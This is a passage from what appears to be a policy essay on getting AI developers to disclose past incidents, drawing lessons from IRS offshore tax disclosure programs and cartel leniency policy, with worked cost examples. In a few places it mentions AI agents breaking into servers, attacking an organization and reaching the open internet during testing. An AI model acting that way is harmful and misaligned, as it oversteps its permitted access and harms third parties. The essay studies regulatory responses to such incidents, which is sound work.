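But the two biggest admissions came before that date, OpenAI's by 12 days and Anthropic's by three. Most of the later ones carried little legal risk. The January break-in and the earliest of OpenAI's six cases happened in the year before enforcement, and it is doubtful that the Commission can fine companies for that period. Events like the visa forms were probably never reportable. So the companies were mostly admitting to embarrassing events rather than missed legal duties. The harder test will come when a developer discovers that it failed to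 report an incident it clearly had to report after August 2026. The wiki may turn out to be such a case, but outsiders had already found it.

Other pressures to disclose grew at the same time. Victims and investigators were finding incidents, and reporters and members of Congress kept asking for more information. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so it was finding more to disclose. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in late October, less than three weeks after its report on the police tip. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to disclose old failures first, since investors can sue over a serious omission from the offering documents. Any of these could explain why disclosure continued, even if the Commission's powers discouraged it somewhat.

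The number of unreported incidents is also unknown, so the published ones could be most of the total or a small part of it.

The sequence of disclosures better shows what a first report leads to. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed a break-in that was ten days old, and eight weeks later it was describing events from October 2025. Anthropic first disclosed three incidents and had to add a fourth within six weeks. The chance that a report exposes earlier incidents (q in the earlier model) looks high for AI developers, because a first admission leads evaluators, journalists and lawmakers to ask what else happened. When q is high, a long lookback period discourages reporting unless the authority limits what developers that report must pay for earlier years.

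In the statements quoted here, the companies do not say that scrutiny has discouraged them from disclosing failures. OpenAI has instead asked California to strengthen its law, and Chen hoped the company's disclosures would inform shared standards and regulation. These statements are weak evidence of OpenAI's private reasoning, since a developer hiding an old failure would be unlikely to admit that it was afraid to report it. They are consistent with a company that already faces the consequences of disclosing its failures and wants its competitors to face them too.

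## Offshore tax disclosure: programs that fix how many past years must be settled

An AI developer that reports an old failure can't know how many earlier years it will have to answer for. Americans who hid money in foreign bank accounts once faced the same uncertainty. Between 2009 and 2018, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran four programs that greatly reduced that uncertainty. Participants disclosed a set number of past years and paid a published penalty, and in return the IRS did not seek their prosecution. More than 56,000 people took part and paid $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, according to the IRS (2018).

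### The four programs and what replaced them

Americans must pay tax on income from foreign accounts and, if the accounts total more than $10,000, report them to the government every year. Failing to report carried the heavier penalty. At the time of the programs, someone who willfully left an account unreported could owe the greater of $100,000 or half the balance for each violation. The programs replaced these penalties with a single "offshore penalty", a percentage of the highest total value the accounts reached during the years covered.

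| Program | Open to applicants | Past years covered | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | March 23 to October 15, 2009 | Six (2003–2008) | 20% of the highest value |
| 2011 | February 8 to September 9, 2011 | Eight (2003–2010) | 25% of the highest value |
| 2012 | January 2012 to June 2014 | The latest eight | 27.5% of the highest value |
| 2014 | July 1, 2014 to September 28, 2018 | The latest eight | 27.5%, or 50% if the authorities had publicly named the bank |
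| Replacement practice | After September 28, 2018 | The latest six, as a rule | 75% of the unpaid tax for the worst year, plus up to 50% of the account |
| Proposed revision | Proposed December 22, 2025 | The latest six | 20% of the unpaid tax for each year, plus a yearly penalty for unreported accounts |

In the programs from 2011 on, participants also paid the unpaid tax, interest, and another 20 percent of that tax. Some people qualified for a lower offshore penalty. In 2012, for example, the IRS charged 12.5 percent on accounts that had never exceeded $75,000.

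The protection from prosecution changed little from one program to the next. If a disclosure was truthful, timely and complete, the IRS would not recommend criminal charges to the Department of Justice. In its guidance for the 2014 program, the IRS wrote that this would generally eliminate the risk of prosecution, which can lead to up to five years in prison for tax evasion and up to ten for willfully failing to report an account. The promise is vaguer under the replacement practice. Wielobob (2018), a deputy commissioner, writes in the memorandum *IRS Updates Voluntary Disclosure Practice* only that participants can "potentially avoid criminal prosecution". The 2025 proposal would restore a firm commitment to those who comply fully.

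In the 2012 and 2014 programs, the offshore penalty settled any tax that participants owed on their foreign accounts for years before the period covered. Someone who had hidden an account since 1995 could settle eight years and owe nothing for the rest. People who stayed silent had no such limit, and the IRS warned that it might examine those earlier years if it found them before they came forward. The economics of self-reporting favors this combination of a short lookback period for people who report and a long one for everyone else. But participants had to sign agreements giving the IRS more time to assess the years they disclosed.

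People who had made honest mistakes could use a separate route, the Streamlined Filing Compliance Procedures. It required only three years of corrected tax returns and charged US residents 5 percent of the accounts' value, but it gave no protection from prosecution. By March 2018, about 65,000 taxpayers had used it, more than had joined the four programs combined.

### Disclosure, silence and quiet disclosure

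The IRS illustrated the 2014 terms with a hypothetical taxpayer who has kept $1 million in a foreign account since before 2005. The account earns $50,000 a year in undeclared income, on which the taxpayer owes $17,500 in tax. By 2012 the account holds $1.4 million. Entering the program would cost $553,000 plus interest: $140,000 in tax for eight years, a $28,000 penalty on that tax, and an offshore penalty of $385,000.

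If the taxpayer stays silent and the IRS finds the account, the tax and the 20 percent penalty are the same, but the penalties for six unreported years could reach $3,825,000, for a total of $3,993,000 before any penalty for fraud. The IRS seldom had reason to seek that much. In 2015 it told its examiners to limit the total penalty for unreported accounts, in most cases, to half the highest balance. Under that limit, the taxpayer would owe $700,000 for not reporting the account and $868,000 in all.

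The taxpayer could also make a "quiet disclosure" by correcting the old returns and paying the tax and interest without entering the program. If the IRS never examines the corrected returns, this costs $140,000 plus interest.

| Choice | If the IRS doesn't investigate | If it does, and limits the account penalty | If it does, and charges the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the program | $553,000 | $553,000 | $553,000 |
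| Disclose quietly | $140,000 | $868,000 | $3,993,000 |
| Stay silent | Nothing | $868,000 | $3,993,000 |

Suppose the IRS has a 40 percent chance of catching a silent taxpayer and a 10 percent chance of examining a quiet disclosure. With the limited penalty, the expected cost is about $347,000 for silence and $213,000 for quiet disclosure, both less than the program. With the maximum penalty, silence costs about $1.6 million, but quiet disclosure costs $525,000, still slightly less than the program. To make the program cheaper than quiet disclosure, the IRS would have to examine more than 57 percent of quiet disclosures if it limits the penalty, or more than 11 percent if it charges the maximum.

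These figures leave out the risk of prison, and avoiding that risk was the main reason to pay for the program. A taxpayer who had only been careless faced little risk of prosecution and could save a lot by quietly filing corrected returns outside the program. This was much riskier for a taxpayer who had used a shell company to hide the account, because the corrected returns would draw attention to it without giving any protection from prosecution.

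The IRS tried to close this gap. In 2009 it invited people who had already made quiet disclosures to move into the program by September 23, according to Tax Notes' *IRS Revises FAQ on Voluntary Disclosure Program for Offshore Accounts*. By 2012 it was reviewing corrected returns that reported more income, and anyone it selected for examination could no longer get the 27.5 percent rate, according to the IRS's *Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program Frequently Asked Questions and Answers 2012*.

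In *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how well this worked. It matched corrected returns for 2003 to 2008 with other information about taxpayers' foreign activity and found more than 10,000 potential quiet disclosures, many more than the IRS had detected. A match does not prove that someone was avoiding penalties, but it is a reason for the IRS to investigate. The office also noted that the number of taxpayers reporting foreign accounts had nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010, to 516,000. Some of them may have begun reporting old accounts without correcting earlier returns or paying anything for past years. The IRS had not investigated this possibility.

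### Was it the amnesty or the threat?

The 2009 program opened a month after UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, agreed to pay $780 million and admitted helping American customers evade tax. In August 2009, while the program was still open, UBS's customers learned that the Swiss authorities would process a US request for about 4,450 accounts. The IRS (2014) credits publicity about enforcement against foreign banks for the strong demand, with 15,000 disclosures before the October deadline and another 3,000 afterwards. Taxpayers who came forward that autumn were responding both to an attractive offer and to a growing chance that a bank would hand over their names, so we can't tell from the number of applicants how much each contributed.

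Johannesen, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used IRS records to compare the number of people reporting foreign accounts with the number earlier trends would have predicted. They estimate that US enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion in total, mostly in tax havens. Reported investment income rose by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which brought in $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in extra tax. Most of these people disclosed their accounts outside the disclosure programs, without admitting that they had broken the rules before.

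So the threat appears to have persuaded many people whom the amnesty didn't. The estimate can't rule out that the programs helped indirectly, since people also learned from the publicity that the IRS was looking. But program participants paid tax for six or eight past years as well as on future income, while people who quietly began reporting their accounts mostly paid only on future income. An authority that only wants people to comply from now on may need little more than a credible threat. If it also wants to learn about the past, it has to leave people better off for disclosing past violations than for quietly starting to comply.

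Participants also had to name the banks and advisers who had helped them, which increased the threat to people who had not come forward. According to the IRS, the 2009 disclosures helped its investigations of individuals and institutions. In 2013 the Department of Justice offered Swiss banks a similar program, and about 80 banks eventually signed agreements. A bank paid 20 percent of the value of the undeclared American accounts it held on August 1, 2008, 30 percent for accounts opened between then and the end of February 2009, and 50 percent for those opened later. The rates were higher for later accounts because banks already had the UBS case as a warning when they opened them. Banks could reduce what they owed by showing that a customer had disclosed the account to the IRS, so they had reason to press their customers to disclose.

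Argentina's 2013 amnesty charged no penalty to people who put their hidden money into special government securities, yet it brought in well under 1 percent of GDP. The 2016 amnesty charged up to 15 percent, and Argentines declared assets worth 21 percent of GDP, according to *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo 2022), a study of Argentine tax records. The declarations also widened the base of the country's wealth tax. The threat of detection had grown mainly because Argentina was due to begin receiving account data automatically from other countries in 2017. But a new government had also taken office and lifted currency controls, and Argentines may have trusted it more with their money. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the account data, though it does show that a generous offer can fail when people doubt either that anyone will catch them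 or that the government will keep its word.

### Waiting for the next amnesty

An amnesty deadline gets people to come forward only if they believe it. The IRS designed its second offshore disclosure program, in 2011, partly for people who had come too late for the first. In its *2011 Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Initiative Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2011), the agency warned that anyone who came forward after September 9, 2011 would miss the special terms and face all applicable penalties. Four months after that deadline, it opened a third program and offered its terms to the people who had missed the second. Latecomers did pay more each time. The penalty rose from 20 percent in the first program to 27.5 percent in the third, an increase of $105,000 on a $1.4 million account. But after the IRS had reopened its offer twice, people had little reason to fear a third deadline.

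The cost of this can be worked out for the taxpayer in the IRS's example. Suppose the taxpayer has decided that permanent silence is too risky, but is tempted to wait a year. There is a 10 percent chance that the IRS will find the account in that time, which would cost $868,000. If the same program will still be open next year, waiting has an expected cost of about $585,000, against $553,000 for disclosing now, so the taxpayer discloses. If the taxpayer expects next year's program to charge only 20 percent, the bill for a late disclosure falls to $448,000 and waiting costs about $490,000, so the taxpayer waits. (Both figures ignore interest and the extra year of tax.)

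People who expect amnesties may also comply less. In *Amazing Grace* (1990), Alm, McKee and Beck ran a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and chose how much of it to report for tax. Average compliance fell after an amnesty, and it improved when stricter enforcement followed. The participants were students playing for small sums rather than millionaires with Swiss accounts, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

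A permanent program on stable terms removes the reason to wait for a better one, and the 2012 program had no deadline. The IRS also warned that it could raise the penalty or close the program at any time, so waiting risked worse terms. Starting in 2014, the offshore penalty rose to 50 percent once the authorities had publicly named a taxpayer's bank as under investigation or cooperating. The higher rate applied to all of the taxpayer's accounts, not only those at that bank. For the taxpayer in the example, it would have raised the cost of the program to $868,000, the same as being caught under the limited penalty, so the only remaining reason to join would have been protection from prosecution. Taxpayers could not join at all once the IRS had evidence against them specifically.

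The eight-year period still rewarded waiting in one way, because it moved forward each year and excluded years in which the taxpayer had complied. The IRS gives the example of someone who began reporting a hidden account correctly for 2009, applied in January 2014, and had to settle only 2005 to 2008. By the same rule, an application two years later would have covered only 2007 and 2008, and by the middle of 2017 nothing would have remained to settle. A person could therefore stop breaking the rules, say nothing, and wait until the program no longer covered the earlier violations. The IRS could still pursue fraud in those years, but only if it discovered it.

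Another drawback of a permanent offer is that people can plan around it before they break the rules. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2017) shows in a model that the option to disclose later at a reduced fine makes evasion more attractive, although the government still gains revenue after administrative costs. The paper then tests the effect on evasion using the 2009 US program and international data on bank deposits in tax havens, and finds that evasion increased. The test measures evasion only indirectly, because a deposit in a tax haven isn't necessarily untaxed, and an account that moves from a shell company to its American owner's name can look like new American money. Enforcement against UBS was also increasing at the time, though that should have discouraged deposits. The result supports the warning from economic theory that forgiving past breaches on generous terms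 weakens deterrence, and a permanent program has the same problem unless disclosing costs nearly as much as staying silent would.

The practice that replaced the programs in 2018 is permanent and much less generous. For the account in the IRS's example, the taxpayer would owe up to about $818,000: $105,000 in tax for six years, a $13,125 fraud penalty for the worst year, and up to $700,000 in penalties for not reporting the account. That is about 50% more than the 2014 program charged, even though it covers two fewer years, so the length of the lookback period is by itself a poor guide to what a disclosure costs. If the taxpayer and the examiner can't agree, Wielobob's memorandum lets the examiner extend the case to every year of the breach and seek the maximum penalties.

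Few people have accepted these terms. The IRS completed only 161 cases between September 28, 2018 and August 31, 2024, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Voluntary Disclosure Practice Changes* (2026), a post by the official who represents taxpayers within the IRS. She blames the practice's structure and penalties. She also objects that participants can't appeal when they disagree with an examiner, a right the 2018 memorandum had kept. Penalties can't be the whole explanation, because disclosures had already fallen from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017, under programs whose basic penalty rate hardly changed after 2012. By then many people with hidden accounts had come forward, used the streamlined route or begun reporting quietly. Foreign banks had also started sending account data to the IRS under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act,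 and the agency gave better data as one reason for closing the last program.

A proposal that the IRS (2025) opened for comment until March 22, 2026, would replace the 75 percent penalty for one year with a 20 percent penalty for each of six years. Despite the lower rate, the penalty on the example account would rise from $13,125 to $21,000. The Taxpayer Advocate Service warned that the yearly charges could add up like this. The proposal could still be cheaper overall with a lower penalty for not reporting the account. At $10,000 a year, that penalty would be $60,000 and the total $186,000. But Darling de Cortes (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, notes that the IRS has not confirmed that it would use this lower amount. Until it does, taxpayers can't compare the cost of disclosure with the risk of staying silent. The proposal would also require full payment within three months, which would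 exclude people who want to come forward but can't pay that quickly. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Voluntary Disclosure Update May Fail to Lure Rich Tax Cheats* (2025) reported that taxpayers might still hesitate.

### What carries over to AI developers

The cap on past years is the easiest feature to apply to AI developers, but a regulator would have to avoid a window that moves with the report date. If developers had to account only for the two years before they reported, one that repaired its monitoring could wait two years and then have nothing to declare. Counting back from the date the breach ended would remove this incentive to delay.

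A separate route for honest mistakes could also help, because developers often can't tell whether an old near miss was reportable. The IRS asked people using the streamlined route to certify that they had not acted willfully, and it could partly check this against bank records. An AI regulator that sees only what developers choose to show it would have to rely more on their word.

Penalties would be harder to set for AI failures than for unpaid tax. The IRS and the taxpayer can both calculate the unpaid tax and agree on a bank balance, but an AI failure that harmed nobody has no such figure. Most of the bill in the IRS's example, however, is a penalty for failing to report an account, which the IRS set without measuring any harm. A regulator could similarly publish a fixed charge for each late incident report, with higher charges for more serious incidents. Counting the incidents would be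 difficult. A taxpayer either reported an account in 2010 or didn't, but the number of reportable incidents in two years of agent logs depends on how hard the developer looks and how it interprets the law.

Detection differs much more. The offshore programs worked when banks were under pressure to hand over names, and a bank facing its own penalty had no reason to protect its customers. For AI failures, nobody automatically sends regulators the equivalent of a bank's customer list. Without better detection, an amnesty for old AI failures would resemble Argentina's in 2013 and might attract few reports even with a low penalty. Requiring developers to give evaluators regular access to their logs would probably help such a program more than cutting its penalty further.

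The other inducements are also weaker for developers. A company can't go to prison, so protection from prosecution matters less to it than to an individual with a Swiss account, though its executives may value that protection. Taxpayers could expect privacy as one of 56,000 participants, and few outsiders had grounds to sue them. A frontier developer is one of perhaps a dozen companies, so its settlement would probably become news and lead to further claims.

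Quiet disclosure would be easy for a developer. It could repair its monitoring, report every new incident on time and never mention the old ones, as some taxpayers did when they began reporting their offshore accounts. A regulator could look for this by examining companies that start to report a type of incident they had never reported, which is close to what the Government Accountability Office wanted the IRS to do. But a company that expected its first report to trigger an examination would have a reason not to file it. The regulator could discourage reporting less by asking every developer the same question about earlier incidents, with a published and limited charge for those it admits. Under the EU's rules on false answers, a developer would then take a new risk each time it hid the old failures.

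## Cartel leniency: immunity for the first to confess, and the effect of later lawsuits

Members of a cartel, a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or share out customers, have more to fear than people with secret offshore accounts did. Account holders feared that a bank would hand over their names, but in a cartel every partner knows about the breach and can gain by confessing it. Competition authorities built their leniency programs on that fear, and the programs have exposed cartels that had run for a decade or more. Applications fell sharply after 2015, however. A common explanation is that a confession now brings private lawsuits, which no competition authority can waive.

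### Immunity, discounts and markers

In the United States cartels are crimes, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division offers leniency to one company per cartel. The policy is in *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. A company avoids criminal charges if it reports the cartel before the division has heard of it from anyone else, confesses fully, cooperates throughout the investigation and does its best to compensate the victims. It must not have forced others to take part or clearly led the cartel. Its current directors and employees also avoid charges if they cooperate. A company can still qualify after an investigation has begun if it is the first to do so and the division doesn't yet have enough evidence to convict it, but the division then decides whether to protect its staff.

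A company seldom knows all the facts when it first suspects a violation, so the division lets it reserve its place in line with a "marker". To get one, the company reports that it has found signs of a violation, names the industry or product, and identifies itself. While it holds the marker, it can investigate, and no other member of the same cartel can get one. Daniel Glad, who leads the division's criminal enforcement, urged companies in 2026 to ask for a marker without waiting to finish an internal investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

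The European Commission fines companies but can't imprison anyone. Its 2006 leniency notice gives full immunity to the first company whose evidence lets the Commission carry out a targeted inspection or prove the cartel. Unlike the American division, the Commission also publishes discounts for companies that later bring evidence of significant value. It can grant a marker to a company seeking immunity, but doesn't have to.

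| Applicant | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First to qualify | No criminal charges | No fine |
| Next | No leniency, though it can negotiate a plea | 30 to 50 percent off the fine |
| The one after that | The same | 20 to 30 percent off |
| Any others | The same | Up to 20 percent off |

Waiting is risky when only the first company to confess gets full immunity. Suppose an authority working alone would catch one cartel in twenty, and the fine is 100. If a company had only the authority to fear, its expected fine for staying silent would be 5. If there is also a 50 percent chance that a partner will confess, the expected fine rises to 52.5 (half of 100, plus half of 5). Every member can make the same calculation, which makes a confession even more likely. Leniency can therefore work even where inspectors find almost nothing on their own. In the same situation, Kaplow and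 Shavell's lone offender would report only in return for a nearly complete waiver.

Authorities have come to depend on these confessions. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017. All but two of the investigations in that review had started with an immunity applicant. In Spain, leniency applications led to 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022.

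### One confession covers the whole cartel

Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition enforcement, the Commission has five years from the end of a cartel to fine its members. As with fines on AI developers, investigative steps can extend this to ten years. Because the period starts only when the cartel ends, the fine can cover much older conduct. In 2016 the Commission fined European truck makers €2.93 billion for a cartel that ran from 1997 to 2011. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, paid no fine for any of the 14 years.

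Authorities can fine firms for conduct far in the past, but immunity covers the entire reported cartel. For the authority's own fine, immunity therefore works like the report that settles the past in the earlier calculation, and a longer history makes confessing more attractive.

The Commission's notice also protects some companies that are too late for immunity. If one of them is the first to supply compelling evidence that the cartel lasted longer than the Commission knew, the Commission ignores the additional years when it sets that company's fine, but can count them against the others. An AI regulator could use a similar rule for a developer whose report of one incident reveals several older ones.

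### Do leniency programs reduce the number of cartels?

A 1993 reform made US leniency automatic for a company that came forward before an investigation, and extended the protection to cooperating employees. Lapenta reports that the rate of applications rose about twenty-fold. That doesn't show whether there were fewer cartels afterwards, because applications could also have risen if more companies had cartels to confess.

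Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled how cartels form and break up, and tested the model's predictions on all the division's indictments and similar criminal charges over 20 years. Cartel discoveries rose immediately after the reform and then, according to Lapenta, quickly fell back to their earlier level. The initial rise remained after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the division's budget and the fines it imposed. Miller concludes that the results are consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

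Cartel discoveries can return to their old level even when leniency is working. Suppose 100 cartels are active, ten new ones form every year, and the authority finds one in ten each year. If leniency lets it find one in five, it discovers 20 in the first year, but the pool then shrinks to 50 and discoveries return to ten a year. If leniency also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries settle below ten. The method's weakness is that nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden, and discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels had become better at keeping secrets.

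Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sees every cartel. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, had participants play competing firms that could form a cartel by narrowing a range of acceptable prices until they agreed on one. With a leniency program, participants formed fewer cartels, and those they formed were less successful at keeping prices high. No cartel survived more than one round. These results may depend partly on how little the participants could say to each other. In a 2007 experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, which allowed free conversation but lasted only one round, leniency lowered prices without reducing the number of cartels.

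*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) compared several policies in an experiment. Fines without leniency led participants to form fewer cartels, but prices in the remaining cartels rose. Members were willing to report a partner who cheated, even though they would be fined too, and this threat helped enforce the cartel. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the experimenters paid rewards to those who reported.

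Leniency cases can also take up staff who would otherwise look for cartels themselves, a danger that neither experiment covers. The economists Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, whose work Lapenta summarizes, examined this problem. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority can handle 20 cases a year. Without leniency it finds all 20 itself, so each cartel faces a 20 percent chance of discovery. Now suppose that 15 cartels confess and each confession takes as much work as an ordinary case. The authority can then run only five investigations of its own, and each of the 85 silent cartels faces about a 6 percent chance of discovery. If a confession takes a third of the work, the authority can run 15 investigations, and the chance is about 18 percent.

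Harrington and Chang find that leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong as before. If leniency cases displace that enforcement, the number can rise, particularly when penalties are low. An AI regulator could have the same problem if processing incident reports left its staff no time to look for unreported ones.

### The fall in applications

Leniency applications fell by 65 percent between 2015 and 2021 in the 51 jurisdictions for which the OECD had complete data. They fell by 58 percent in OECD member countries and by 60 percent in Europe. The decline began well before the pandemic, which made it worse.

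A later OECD review gives the change for each year, excluding the United States. Compounding those changes from a 2015 base of 100 gives a rough picture of the decade.

| Year | Applications (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2017 | 75 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 67 |
| 2020 | 36 |
| 2021 | 41 |
| 2022 | 50 |
| 2023 | 79 |
| 2024 | 63 |

Leniency applications later recovered. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, though they fell again by a fifth the following year. Any explanation of the decline should also account for this recovery.

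### Follow-on claims

An immunity applicant avoids the fine, but overcharged customers can still sue it. In 2014 the EU adopted a directive to make such suits easier, and member states wrote it into law over the next few years, just as applications were falling. Lapenta explains that the applicant is an attractive target because it usually has no reason to appeal against the authority's decision. The decision therefore becomes final for the applicant before it does for the other cartel members, and claimants can sue the applicant first.

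Damages also bring back some of the discouraging effect that a long past has on reporting. Suppose each year of a cartel adds 30 to a member's fine and 20 to the damages it would owe, and a silent member has a 50 percent chance of exposure. The member reports, because it would then pay 20 per year in damages, compared with an average of 25 per year if it stayed silent. A longer cartel raises both amounts in proportion, so it doesn't change the decision.

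But EU law caps the fine at 10 percent of a company's annual turnover, and nothing caps the damages. If the cap is 150 in this example, the fine stops growing after five years.

| Length of cartel | Cost of reporting (damages only) | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40 | 50 |
| 5 years | 100 | 125 |
| 7 years | 140 | 145 |
| 8 years | 160 | 155 |
| 10 years | 200 | 175 |

From the eighth year on, the company stays silent. Immunity would still cancel the whole fine, but by then the fine is too small a share of what the company would owe to make confessing worthwhile.

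Legislators have tried to limit this effect by protecting immunity recipients in damages suits. In the United States, a cartel member normally owes three times the harm caused by the entire cartel. Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* explains that under a 2004 law, leniency recipients who cooperate with the plaintiffs owe only the harm from their own sales, without tripling. If three companies of equal size each overcharged their customers by 10, the one with leniency would owe 10, and the others could each face a claim for up to 90 before anyone settles.

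The EU has never tripled damages, so it has less room to reduce them for a company that confesses. Its directive makes the immunity recipient liable to its own direct and indirect customers, and to other victims only if the rest of the cartel can't pay them in full. Courts can't order the disclosure of leniency statements. Lapenta points out that this protection is incomplete, because the authority's published decision may reveal much of what the company said. Some economists would therefore exempt the immunity recipient from all damages and leave the other members to pay. Victims might then not be fully compensated if those members ran out of money.

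It is unclear how much of the decline follow-on claims explain. Lapenta looks at nine EU countries that recently introduced rules on follow-on claims and had many leniency applications. Applications declined afterwards in most of them, but in some the decline had started earlier, and in others applications later recovered. A laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues found effects in the direction the theory predicts. When victims could claim damages, cartels became more stable and participants applied for leniency noticeably less often, although the drop in applications was not statistically significant.

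Lawsuits probably do discourage some confessions, but a change in damages law can't have caused the whole decline in leniency applications. The main evidence is from the US, where applications fell just as starkly even though private suits have been common for decades (Competition Policy International, 2022). The recovery in 2023 also came while the EU's damages rules were still in force.

### Rival explanations

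The most hopeful explanation for the fall in applications is that there are fewer cartels to report. Authorities imposed some of the largest competition fines ever from 2016 to 2018, which may have deterred companies from forming cartels. Applications also fell faster than cartel decisions, as might happen if authorities were working through a shrinking supply. But the number of decisions is weak evidence about hidden cartels, and Lapenta cites European and American studies suggesting that the share of undetected cartels has stayed high and fairly stable for decades.

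Another possibility is that companies no longer expect authorities to catch them. The OECD found that the number of new cartel investigations fell by about a third over the decade. In 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors out of offices, surprise inspections fell by 64 percent and leniency applications by 46 percent. This is the best evidence for a link between the two, though the pandemic disrupted companies as well as inspectors. In 2021 inspections more than doubled, while applications rose by only 12 percent, with larger increases in the next two years. Companies may take time to notice that the risk has returned. The effect also runs the other way, since fewer applications lead to fewer investigations.

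Applying has also become more burdensome. A company in a worldwide cartel may need to apply in many countries, and might be first in one and fourth in another. Immunity in one country doesn't bind prosecutors elsewhere, or even other agencies in the same country. UBS, the Swiss bank at the center of the offshore tax cases, received immunity from a €2.5 billion EU fine over a cartel in interest rate derivatives. The US Department of Justice then prosecuted the bank for wire fraud, and it paid fines to financial regulators in the United States and Britain. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, 17 percent of practitioners and 13 percent of regulators blamed the decline in immunity applications mainly on paperwork and the demands of cooperation. Both shares are modest, and people who handle applications may notice the paperwork more than a board of directors does.

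Companies also have less reason to confess early if they expect a good settlement later. Around 40 percent of cartel investigations in OECD countries between 2017 and 2021 ended in a settlement, typically with a reduced fine. A cartel member may therefore wait to see whether the authority builds a strong case before cooperating.

Lapenta doesn't think any single explanation is enough, and that seems right. Most of these problems appeared after the program had been working well for years, which is an uncomfortable fact for a regulator designing a program for AI developers.

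### Prompt reporting and the second race

In April 2022 the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division began requiring companies that seek leniency to report promptly after they discover the cartel (*Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*). Clifford Chance (2022) objected that the changes replaced bright-line rules with discretionary standards, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

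The condition penalizes slow reporting, however old the cartel is. A company that discovers a 12-year-old cartel this week can still get leniency if it reports quickly. But a company whose lawyers have known about a cartel for two years may no longer qualify, and would then have little to gain from coming forward. The rule therefore encourages companies to report new discoveries sooner but discourages reports from those that have already waited. The same trade-off would arise for an AI developer that had already missed a reporting deadline, so a regulator might pair a promptness rule with a short period in which companies could still report what they already knew.

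The division has also begun paying insiders through a reward program it started with the US Postal Service in May 2025. It announced the first award in early 2026. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) describes a $1 million payment to a person whose information led to a $3.28 million fine for rigging bids in online car auctions. A department official described a "frenzy" of new reports in the program's first eight months, but that doesn't show how many of the reports were useful.

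In the 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad says the rewards have added a second race, between a company and its own insiders. When a company was competing only with its partners, it could take several weeks to decide whether to report, but now an employee may report first. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 immunity or leniency cases decided in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. Most of those cases must have begun before the rewards did, so the increase is weak evidence about their effect.

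### Why AI failures usually produce no race

A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server normally has no partner in the breach, so nobody can confess first and leave it with the whole penalty. Victims, evaluators or its own staff might still report it, but none of them gains immunity by doing so, and some will never learn what happened. If a regulator simply copied cartel leniency, developers could therefore gain immunity by confessing, but they would have less reason to hurry than cartel members, who fear that a partner will confess first.

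Immunity would also be harder to justify for a lone developer. When one cartel member goes free, the authority can still use its evidence to fine all the others, and companies thinking of forming a cartel know that most of them will pay. If a lone developer receives full immunity, nobody pays, so the offer weakens deterrence more.

Markers could still be useful, though not for holding a place in a queue. A developer that finds something odd in its logs could use one to establish the date it came forward, then take a few weeks to work out what its agents had done. That would remove one reason for delay, the fear of filing a report that later turns out to be wrong.

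### When several developers share a failure

The race to confess could return if several developers had the same problem. They might use the same testing contractor, whose environment lets agents reach the open internet, build on the same flawed software, or discover that their agents attacked the same organization. Each developer's failure to report would be a separate breach, so they would not be partners as cartel members are. But the regulator would learn from one company's report where to look for the others.

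Suppose two developers have each failed to report an incident caused by the same contractor. The fine is 100, a developer that reports pays 20, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding each incident without a report. A developer that thinks it is alone expects silence to cost 10, so it stays silent. If it knows about the other developer, it might estimate a 50 percent chance that the other reports and an 80 percent chance that such a report leads the regulator to its own incident. Its risk of discovery then rises to 46 percent, so silence has an expected cost of 46, compared with 20 for reporting.

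Lawsuits and lost business can undo this, as they may have done for cartels. If public exposure costs each developer a further 100, silence costs 92 (46 percent of 200) and reporting costs 120. Even if the fine were waived completely, reporting would still cost 100. To restore the race at the reduced fine of 20, legislators would have to lower the reporter's outside costs below 72, perhaps by limiting what plaintiffs could claim from it. Protection from follow-on claims therefore matters even in the situation that most resembles a cartel.

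However, rewarding only the first developer to report would be a mistake. One cartel member's evidence may be enough to convict everyone, but in a shared AI failure the regulator needs every developer's logs, because each developer's logs record what its own agents did. After the first report, a developer with no hope of a discount would have little reason to volunteer its logs, so the EU's graded discounts suit this situation better. A regulator could also offer the same reduction to every developer that reports within, say, 30 days of learning about a shared flaw, though this would somewhat weaken the incentive to report first.

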